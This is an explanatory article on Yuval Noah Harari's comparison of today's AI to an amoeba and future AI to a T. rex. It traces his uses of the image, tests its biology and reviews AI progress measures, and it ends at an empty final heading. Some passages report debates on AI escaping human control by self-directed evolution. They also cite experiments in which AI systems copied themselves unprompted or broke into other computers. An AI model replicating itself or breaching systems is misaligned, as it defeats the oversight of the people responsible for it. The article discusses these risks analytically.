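# Yuval Noah Harari's comparison of today's AI to an amoeba and future AI to a T. rex

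## What did Harari say, and where?

Since 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has compared the AI of the day to an amoeba and a far more powerful future AI to a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. He usually uses the comparison to illustrate how fast AI could develop. Organic evolution took billions of years to get from single-celled organisms to large animals. Harari treats the development of AI as another kind of evolution, which he calls digital or inorganic, and has suggested that it could cover a similar distance in decades or even years.

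Harari is an Israeli historian who became widely known through *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. He later wrote *Homo Deus*, about humanity's future, and *Nexus*, about how people have gathered and spread information since prehistory. His books are available in 65 languages and have sold more than 45 million copies, according to the notes to Big Think's podcast episode *Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). In March 2023 he and other signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. A month later he presented an early form of the comparison on stage.

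### Four occasions, 2023 to 2024

Harari argued in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, his keynote at the Frontiers Forum Live conference in April 2023, that AI had gained enough command of language to endanger civilization, even without consciousness or robot bodies. He mentioned *T. rex* only in the last answer of the question session, after an online questioner asked whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, might already exist. Harari thought this very unlikely and said he did not know how long it would take. But he said AI could do serious harm well before then, because the primitive kind that runs social media had already caused political chaos. He compared AI to the first organisms four billion years ago, saying it had "just crawled out of the organic soup". He then said how long it might take to reach *T. rex* or *Homo sapiens*: "Not four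 billion years. It could be just 40 years."

He did not yet call AI an amoeba, though the word had come up a few minutes earlier, when a philosopher in the audience asked why he preferred "alien" to "artificial" intelligence. He told her that people count an amoeba as alive and place a virus somewhere on the border. The 40 years look more like a figure of speech than a calculation. The number is four billion with eight zeros removed, and Harari applied it to both the dinosaur and human beings, though they are tens of millions of years apart.

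By the following month, Harari was comparing AI itself to an amoeba. The journalist Pedro Pinto interviewed him in May 2023 at the Estufa Fria, a greenhouse garden in Lisbon, according to the listing for the podcast episode *HUMANITY, with Yuval Noah Harari*. The fullest transcript of the amoeba passage is in a blog post, *Harari on AI and the future of humanity*, whose author does not name the place. The passage almost certainly comes from the same interview, because Harari refers in it to "all the plants and trees" outside, and Edelberto Behs, who covered the Lisbon conversation in Portuguese, reported the amoeba comparison along with several neighbouring remarks, including one about Gutenberg's Bible.

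In that transcript, Harari uses the amoeba to illustrate the first of three things he wants people to know about AI, that it is "still just a tiny baby". Outside laboratories and science fiction, he says, AI is only about ten years old. He places it "at the stage of, I don't know, amoebas" and counts ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, among "the amoebas of the AI world". He then asks what a *T. rex* would look like and how long the amoebas would need to become one. He answers that it would take "maybe" a few decades or a few years, rather than billions of years.

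He also gives a reason, which he did not do in his April answer. He says computers are always on, while organisms live in cycles and have to rest. This explains very little of the difference, because an animal that rests for half its life would gain only a factor of two by never resting, and getting from billions of years to decades takes a factor of many millions.

Harari gave his narrowest timescale for the comparison in London, at the CogX festival on 12 September 2023. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reported the talk for the business magazine *Fortune* the same day. Harari told the audience that the pace of development is what "makes it so scary", and that with AI, the amoeba could become a *T. rex* "within 10 or 20 years". He worried that people, who adapt well but need time to do it, would not have the time. In the same talk he guessed that humans would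 remain "in the driver's seat" for five, 10 or 30 years, and said he did not know which.

A year later, Harari made the comparison without the number, in conversation with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at 92NY, a cultural centre in New York. The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, a long transcript of the talk, is undated, but the talk probably took place in September 2024. Harari was on tour with *Nexus*, which came out that month, and the American election was still ahead. Sorkin also mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had spoken "a couple of weeks ago" about information his company suppressed during the pandemic, which Zuckerberg did in a letter to Congress in late August.

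Sorkin asked whether the people who run AI companies were right to think they were doing the most important thing in the history of life. "They could be, yes," Harari answered. He said that life on Earth had been organic for four billion years and that these people were now starting an inorganic evolution. He said GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, "and all these things" were "the amoebas of AI evolution", and asked who could know what the AI dinosaurs would look like. He did not mention *T. rex* by name. He also gave no timescale, perhaps because he had said earlier that evening that nobody could predict how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 50 years.

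| Occasion | AI now | AI later | Time between them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontiers Forum, April 2023 | The first organisms | *T. rex* and *Homo sapiens* | "just 40 years" (about 2063) | Harari |
| Lisbon, May 2023 | Amoebas, including ChatGPT | *T. rex* | A few decades or a few years | *Harari on AI and the future of humanity* |
| CogX, London, 12 September 2023 | An amoeba | *T. rex* | "10 or 20 years" (2033 to 2043) | Taylor |
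| 92NY, New York, probably September 2024 | Amoebas, including GPT-4 | "AI dinosaurs" | None given | The Singju Post |

### What stayed fixed and what moved

In every version, Harari says that AI is still young. He said "We haven't seen anything yet" in both Lisbon and New York, and put AI's age at about ten years in Lisbon and at ten or 15 in New York. His claim about speed, which is probably what most listeners remembered, appears in all three 2023 versions but not in the New York answer.

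Harari suggested 40 years in April 2023, allowed for a few years in the Lisbon interview in May, and suggested 10 or 20 in September, so the dates don't show a forecast that steadily shortened as AI improved. He also presented every figure as a possibility: it *could* be 40 years, *maybe* a few decades, the amoeba *could* become a *T. rex*. His figures range from a few years to 40, and he gave no probability for any part of that range.

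Harari's sense of the pace did change over a longer period. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Rich Roll, transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled that in 2016, the year he gave for *Homo Deus*, AI was a "tiny cloud on the horizon" that might arrive in decades or even centuries. He said things had since moved much faster than he thought anyone had predicted. The 40-year figure from April 2023 sounds cautious beside the later ones, but it was already at the short end of what he remembered expecting in 2016.

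Harari also used the comparison for different purposes. At the Frontiers Forum he used it to support the point that even crude AI can do damage. In London he used it to make an argument about adaptation, which a shorter interval made stronger. In New York he used it to show how large a place in history the founders of AI companies might occupy, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the dinosaurs arrive in ten years or a hundred. If the name at the turning point is Elon Musk or Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Harari said, "that's a big thing".

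### Older uses of the same animals

Harari mentioned amoebas and T. rex in a talk in February 2017, but not yet as stages of AI. In the talk, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he listed "dinosaurs, amoebae, coconuts, and humans" as products of natural selection. He said it made no difference whether you were "a Tyrannosaurus rex or a tomato", because you were made of organic compounds either way. His subject was the coming century, in which he thought humans might replace natural selection with their own design.

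In 2017 Harari used the amoeba and the dinosaur as examples of the same thing, but in 2023 he used them to show how far apart two things can be. His New York answer contains both ideas within a few sentences. He told Sorkin that "nothing major happens" for four billion years, since amoebas, dinosaurs and humans are "all organic", and then went straight on to the AI amoebas and the unknown AI dinosaurs. The ideas fit together awkwardly, because if evolution from amoeba to dinosaur was "more of the same", it is an odd comparison for a change that is supposed to alarm people. Harari could reply that the first remark is about the material life is made of and the second is about the power of what evolves from it, and that a *T. rex* is much more powerful than an amoeba even if both are made of carbon compounds. That is a reasonable reply, but he did not make it on stage.

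Harari also talks about single cells in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a Noema interview about information, but there they stand for individual people rather than today's AI. He says it took "hundreds of millions, billions of years" to get from single-celled organisms to multicellular ones such as elephants and whales. He is asking how large numbers of separate individuals come to work together as one body, and his answer is information and shared stories.

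### "Millions of times faster"

A further phrase, less well sourced, comes from *Yuval Noah Harari: Nexus*, an undated page of interview material in which Harari replies to people who find that AI writes poorly. He says that these are only the very first steps, and that amoebas took billions of years to evolve into dinosaurs, mammals and humans "because organic evolution is slow", whereas "AI evolution, digital evolution is millions of times faster".

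The wording is plausible because it includes his familiar references to billions of years and amoebas, with "We haven't seen anything yet" just before them. The subject of the page suggests a date around the publication of *Nexus* or later. But the quotation remains unconfirmed without a date, a venue or a recording to check it against, and it would be unwise to attribute it to any of the four occasions above. His closest remark on those occasions was in April 2023, when he said that digital evolution moves on "a completely different timescale" but gave no ratio.

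The amoebas in this quotation are also the ordinary biological kind. Harari compares two speeds. He doesn't say here that today's AI *is* an amoeba, and someone could accept the comparison of speeds but reject that claim.

### How publishers changed the line

The people who promoted the Lisbon interview changed the comparison the most, turning an open question about timing into a prediction of catastrophe. They wrote in their blurb that regulation has to stop AI from becoming a "T-Rex" that "will destroy humanity as we know it". In the transcript of the passage, Harari asks what a *T. rex* would look like and how soon it might come, but he doesn't say it would destroy anybody. The blurb is still consistent with his views, since he spoke at CogX a few months later of a possible "end of human history", by which he meant the end of the period that humans dominate.

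In *Fortune*, Taylor quotes Harari as telling the CogX audience that amoebas took "hundreds of thousands of years" to become dinosaurs. That is far too short for the biology, and at the Frontiers Forum and in Lisbon he had spoken of four billion years of evolution. Either he misspoke or someone transcribed him wrongly. The error matters because it shrinks the gap between organic and digital evolution roughly ten-thousandfold, so a reader who knew only this version would get a much tamer comparison than the one Harari usually makes. Taylor also put "[an amoeba]" in square brackets to mark words she supplied, which is harmless because the amoeba appears without brackets in his next sentence.

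Then there is the New York conversation, which lives on mostly as a short clip. The transcript of the clip from Big Think, a media company that publishes talks and interviews, has GPT-4 among the amoebas, as the longer transcript does. When the company put the same material out as a podcast on 15 May 2025, its title was "ChatGPT is the 'amoeba of AI evolution'". Harari had named the model and not the chatbot, and he had spoken of amoebas in the plural. Since he had called ChatGPT an amoeba in Lisbon, the swap does not misrepresent him much. (The clip's transcript also has "4 million years" in one place, directly after a sentence with the correct four billion.)

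The date on the podcast is more likely to mislead. Harari was comparing GPT-4, a model from early 2023, to an amoeba. By May 2025 the conversation was about eight months old, and OpenAI had put newer models than GPT-4 into ChatGPT, so someone who came across the episode then could easily conclude that he was comparing the AI of 2025 to an amoeba.

In July 2026 Harari was in Lisbon again, this time for the Spanish newspaper *El País*. The headline of Jiménez Barca (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari*, uses a different image, AI as a possible "great manipulative psychopath". Editors choose headlines they find striking, so this is not evidence that Harari had given up the amoeba comparison. But the psychopath image is a warning about how an AI might behave towards people, and it does not depend on a timescale.

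## Is evolution a sound comparison for AI?

Harari's comparison works if the point is only that organic evolution was slow and AI development is fast. It can't show how fast AI will advance, because biology provides only the pace of organic evolution, and developers improve AI by methods that differ from natural selection at almost every step. Harari also gets some of the biology wrong, though most of his mistakes barely affect his point.

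### Amoebas, dinosaurs and their dates

The first organisms were not amoebas. All living things share an ancestor that lived about 4.2 billion years ago, according to *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, which describes it as a simple cell like a bacterium, with around 2,600 proteins. That date comes from a molecular clock, which uses dated fossils to convert genetic differences between living species into time. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, calls the signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old "tenuous" and finds abundant signs only from 3.5 billion years ago. Harari's round figure of four billion years falls between the molecular clock date and the evidence from rocks.

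An amoeba is a later and much more elaborate cell, with its genes inside a nucleus. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimated that the nucleus appeared between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago. They put the last common ancestor of all living organisms with nuclei at 1.80 to 1.67 billion years. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* gives a similar 1.78 billion, or about 2.05 billion if one disputed fossil is what its discoverers think it is. The main group of amoebas is younger still, at 1.04 to 1.22 billion years in *Did Terrestrial Diversification of Amoebas (Amoebozoa) Occur in Synchrony with Land Plants?*

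*T. rex* came very late. Its bones are common in the Hell Creek Formation of Montana, according to the count of large dinosaurs in *Dinosaur Census Reveals Abundant Tyrannosaurus and Rare Ontogenetic Stages* (Horner, Goodwin and Myhrvold, 2011). *High precision CA-ID-TIMS U-Pb zircon age for the “Dueling Dinosaurs” locality* (Roberts, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the formation to about 67.1 million years ago. The formation ended with the mass extinction about 66.05 million years ago.

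In the transcript in *Harari on AI and the future of humanity*, Harari compared the age of AI amoebas to "4 billion years ago", which was off by nearly three billion years. Living amoebas are also distant cousins of dinosaurs, not their ancestors. Their line split from the one leading to animals more than a billion years ago and has been evolving ever since. Neither mistake matters much if his point is that AI is young and moving quickly, which he could also make, a little less charmingly, with bacteria.

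A more serious problem is that the comparison treats evolution as a ladder from low to high. Stephen Jay Gould made the standard case against this idea in *Full House* (1996). He argued that life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so it had room to spread only toward greater complexity. A few lineages became large and complex, while bacteria remained the most common form of life. Evolution branches, and *T. rex* is one of millions of branches. There is therefore no biological answer to how long an amoeba needs to become a *T. rex*, because almost no single-celled lineage became anything like one and evolution was not directed toward that result.

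People have long based predictions about machines on a mistaken idea of evolution. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They write that many such forecasts assumed that natural selection drives life towards more complexity and intelligence, which made machines look like the next stage.

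The idea of steady progress from simple to advanced fits AI better than it fits biological evolution. AI companies want more capable systems, test for capability and drop the models that fall behind. Harari may well be right that AI will keep advancing, but that would be because people are deliberately improving it, and the history of dinosaurs is not evidence for his prediction.

### The speed ratio

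The comparison implies a speed ratio: the time organic evolution took between two stages, divided by the time AI is expected to take between the stages likened to them. From first life to *T. rex* is about 3.9 billion years. Dividing by the 40 years of Harari's April 2023 answer gives a ratio of nearly 100 million, and dividing by 20 years gives nearly 200 million. Other starting points give smaller numbers:

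| Starting point | Billions of years ago | Billions of years to *T. rex* | Ratio if AI takes 40 years | Ratio if AI takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life, Harari's figure | 4.0 | 3.9 | 98 million | 197 million |
| First cells with nuclei | 3.0 to 2.25 | 2.9 to 2.2 | 55 to 73 million | 109 to 147 million |
| Last common ancestor of living organisms with nuclei | 1.80 to 1.67 | 1.7 to 1.6 | 40 to 43 million | 80 to 87 million |
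| Main group of amoebas | 1.22 to 1.04 | 1.2 to 1.0 | 24 to 29 million | 49 to 58 million |

The choice of starting point changes the ratio about fourfold, which is modest for numbers of this size. It matters more if the ratio is held fixed and the forecast is recalculated. At the top row's ratio of 98 million, an AI that is already an amoeba would need 10 to 12 years to become a *T. rex*, rather than 40. That is close to the "10 or 20 years" Harari gave in September 2023, when he was already calling AI an amoeba. The match is probably a coincidence, since he was still talking about four billion years when he first called AI an amoeba, in Lisbon.

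Harari's undated remark that digital evolution is "millions of times faster" implies a ratio far too small for his own forecasts. At a ratio of one million, the AI *T. rex* is nearly 4,000 years away, and at five million it is still almost 800 years away. For it to arrive within decades, the ratio would have to be in the tens of millions at least.

Harari can reasonably use the same 40 years for both *T. rex* and *Homo sapiens*. If one year of AI development corresponds to 100 million years of biological evolution, the 66 million years between the two species correspond to about eight months.

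None of this is evidence that the AI *T. rex* will arrive on time. The ratio comes from the forecast, so it can't be used to support that forecast. A forecast of 40 years gives a ratio of about 100 million, while 400 years gives about 10 million. For the ratio to be evidence, someone would have to measure the speed of AI separately, in a unit that also applied to animals. No such unit exists, and a test score for an AI model can't measure the distance between an amoeba and a dinosaur.

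These ratios are easy to calculate but reveal little about how capable a technology will become, as web browsers show. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) loosely likens early browsers such as Mosaic to the first simple organisms, and observes that life took a few billion years to reach complex forms while browsers developed in a few decades. Dividing the first period by the second suggests that browsers evolved about 100 million times faster than life, although the changes were features such as tabs and pop-up blockers.

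### How organisms change, and how AI does

In organic evolution, new variety comes from mutation and the reshuffling of genes. Cells copy DNA very accurately. Boudry and Friederich quote a rate of at most one mutation per ten billion letters per generation, after repairs. Mutations do not arise because an organism needs them. Parents pass their genes to offspring, the variants that help their carriers reproduce become more common, and the process repeats.

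An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and developers train it mostly by gradient descent. A computer runs the model on examples and measures the error in its output. It calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. Then it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with new examples. Mutations, by contrast, arise without regard to whether they help an organism, and natural selection acts on them only afterward.

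Inheritance also differs between animals and AI. An animal cannot pass on through its genes what it learned in life, but a developer can copy a trained model's weights exactly, including everything it learned in training. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and the subtitle of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists Lamarckian and "agent-directed" evolution in AI alongside the Darwinian kind. Hendrycks points out that developers reuse old designs and data even when they start a new model from scratch. Developers also borrow from rivals, so AI lineages mix heavily, whereas new traits in large animals mostly have to arise within their own line of descent.

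Developers choose which AI models to release, and customers choose which to pay for. This is a form of selection, but unlike natural selection, it involves foresight. An engineer can throw out a whole design and start again, but a lineage of animals can't, because some of its members have to survive and reproduce in every generation.

Harari explains the speed by saying that computers never rest, but this leaves all of this out and accounts for only a factor of about two. Hendrycks has a better explanation, which is that the number of generations matters, "not absolute time". Human generations take decades, whereas he thinks several AI generations could fit into minutes once AI systems can copy and edit their own code.

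That could become important, but it doesn't explain the progress that prompted Harari's comparison. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, which gives them a couple of hundred generations in three days. A company that releases a major model a few times a year would need perhaps 40 years to release that many. If a release counts as a generation, AI is slower than much of life and has to make up for it with enormous steps. If each training step counts instead, the generations are quick, but they don't involve rival variants surviving or dying out. Either way, AI improves quickly mostly because its changes are directed. Gradient descent computes which way to adjust the model, and engineers have some idea of what will work. This direction is the best explanation of why AI moves so much faster than evolution, and also the best reason to doubt that it is the same kind of process.

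### Does AI evolve by natural selection?

In March 2023, a month before Harari's first *T. rex* remark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published the strongest case that evolution applies to AI, or soon will. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. The conditions do not refer to DNA, and neither does the Price equation, the standard mathematical description of how a trait becomes more or less common.

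Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. Many different systems exist, developers base new ones on old ones, and users copy and adopt some more than others. Competition leads companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to AI and drop the safeguards that slow them down. He expects the systems that spread best under this pressure to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

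This partly supports Harari's comparison. If Hendrycks is right, "digital evolution" is more than a figure of speech. But Hendrycks's conclusion is about the character of future AI, and Lewontin's conditions don't cover how long a population needs to reach any particular form.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI can meet the three conditions but deny that much follows. Dog breeding meets them too, but breeders control which dogs reproduce, and many have bred for obedience and low aggression, the reverse of what Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich say his argument needs blind selection, in which nobody chooses, and that he shifts from the broad definition to the narrow one. They call AI domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and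 could build AI to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that AI that escaped human control and reproduced by itself would be a grave danger.

Their objection seems right about the AI that Harari called an amoeba, since GPT-4 did not produce its own successor.

It is less clear whether this will continue to hold. AI systems increasingly "participate in developing successors", as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts it, so a flaw in one version can pass into the next. Boudry and Friederich had already argued that an AI planning its own improvements would also be using foresight, so its evolution need not be any blinder than breeding.

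Biologists joined the dispute in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI", AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeding, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an open ecosystem, in which nobody does, and they think AI is moving towards the ecosystem. They also doubt that farm animals are a reassuring precedent, because breeders select cattle for milk while developers select AI for cognitive capacity. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their argument, selecting for cognitive capacity "may erode control".

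One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite them and tests the results. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people wrote the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. He contrasts it with Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

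Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". But the ability removes one practical barrier to an AI population that nobody breeds, so Boudry's position is more reliable as a description of the past than as a forecast.

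### A merger instead of a ladder

The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, compares the arrival of AI to a different event in the history of life, the origin of complex cells. These arose when one simple cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell with energy. In Rao's comparison, humans are the mitochondria and AI is the nucleus. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a similar, openly speculative proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual.

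The details don't map neatly. Kay and colleagues found that the nucleus came before the mitochondrion, whereas humans were here long before AI. But Rao identifies a weakness in Harari's amoeba comparison, which treats AI as a second beginning of life, fresh from the "organic soup". Rao points out that language models grew out of books, websites, code and arguments that people had already put on networked computers. The first cells had no such record to learn from. An AI that starts with the written record of a civilisation has skipped a great deal of evolution, which helps to explain its speed and weakens the comparison with an amoeba.

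## Has AI advanced as fast as the line predicts?

AI has improved enormously since Harari first compared it to an amoeba, and the systems of 2023 already look primitive. But nobody can say whether AI is on schedule to become a *T. rex*, because Harari never described what an AI would have to do to count as one.

Harari's comparison implies that the AI of 2023 was an early, weak form and that far stronger systems would follow within years or decades. Developments since then strongly support the first claim. They also support the second, if "far stronger" only means far stronger than GPT-4.

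### No test for a *T. rex*

Harari's dates run from a few years after May 2023 to about 2063, so the earliest has nearly arrived. Nothing he said settles whether AI has become a *T. rex*. Someone could argue that it has by citing AI's recent mathematical proofs, or that it is still an amoeba by citing an AI agent's failure at a freelance job. He also said only that the change *could* happen by a given date, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it hadn't happened by 2043.

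Choosing a benchmark would only partly solve this. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measuring the size of an advance requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that AI has no such scale. Each existing measure tracks something related to capability and may exaggerate or understate the real gains. This is equally a problem for Harari and for anyone who says that AI has hit a wall.

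The closest thing to a standard for the *T. rex* is probably superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Harari's worry that people will lose control suggests he has something this powerful in mind. By that standard, AI had not reached the *T. rex* stage by December 2026, because the best models still did badly at some work that requires judgement.

### From minutes to hours

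The best-known measure of progress since GPT-4 is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs each AI on every task six times and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

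METR put GPT-4's horizon at a few minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The horizon grew more than a hundredfold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, in under three years.

Cotra's title refers to her own January 2026 forecast, in which she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she found her software forecasts "much too conservative". She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

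The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some of the growth was also easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, so the hundredfold figure overstates how much its successors improved. But even measured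 from 30 minutes, reaching 12 hours is a 24-fold increase.

The bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and a lot of background knowledge. METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests, and they would have rejected roughly half, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap may come from extrapolating the horizons, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do an employee's job unsupervised for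 a day and a half.

### Paid work and mathematics

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-4 is older than the index, but it would almost certainly not have beaten the best agent of October 2025.

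That is a sixteenfold rise in little more than a year, although Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score, so much of the rise depends on a single model.

The change since 2023 is clearest in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American contest for school pupils in which leaving every question blank earned 37.5. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

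The problem concerns the permanent and the determinant, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into one number. Both involve choosing one entry from each row and column and multiplying the entries together, for every possible choice. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. The determinant is fairly quick to compute even for large grids, because the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a power of the grid's size. The new proofs establish that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Both proofs come in a version that a computer can check line by line.

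### Where success is hard to check

AI has advanced most where a computer can check whether it succeeded, and few kinds of work are easier to check than a mathematical proof. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research topic, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

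*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's first results on a wider set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that judgement lagged behind. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

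Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Harari's comparison puts AI at one stage at a time, so it has no obvious place between amoeba and *T. rex* for an AI that can settle a famous open problem but can't design a useful test.

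### Is progress speeding up?

Harari's forecast doesn't depend on AI progress accelerating, but acceleration would make his shorter dates more believable. The most dramatic evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers measure the model's loss on text it has not seen. The loss is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what came next.

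In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models assigned to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

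The steep part of the curve may be a catch-up that can't last, so it doesn't show that AI is now improving seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Progress before 2026 was therefore faster than the loss curve suggests. Two broader indices show no sudden break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), and METR has offered only a tentative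 explanation for the mismatch with the loss curve.

Other evidence points to a smaller acceleration. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising almost twice as fast as before. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check.

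### Chips, money and electricity

In spring 2023 the economist Pierre Lemieux argued in Econlib that artificial minds were unlikely to advance quickly. He was answering an article on AI that Harari had published in *The Economist*. He was not discussing the amoeba comparison, but his objection applies to it. Following Friedrich Hayek, he argued that the human mind and human culture had developed together over a few hundred thousand years. He added that better AI would need "enormous resources", since training GPT-4 might have cost $100 million and costs were rising faster than intelligence.

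Lemieux's argument from history has proved weak, because AI starts from the written record and doesn't have to repeat that history. He was right about the resources, though, and companies have been willing to pay for them. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

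This growth may not last. The rate Epoch AI measured was already down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030, with AI responsible for around three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency thinks slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back growth. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be about 39 times larger after four years. Doubling electricity use could support that only if chips became far more efficient.

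Limited resources didn't stop AI from advancing between 2023 and 2026, but they could slow it before the period Harari named at CogX, 2033 to 2043. Better methods could partly compensate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who thinks that much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently, not just from having more of it.

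### Will people have time to adapt?

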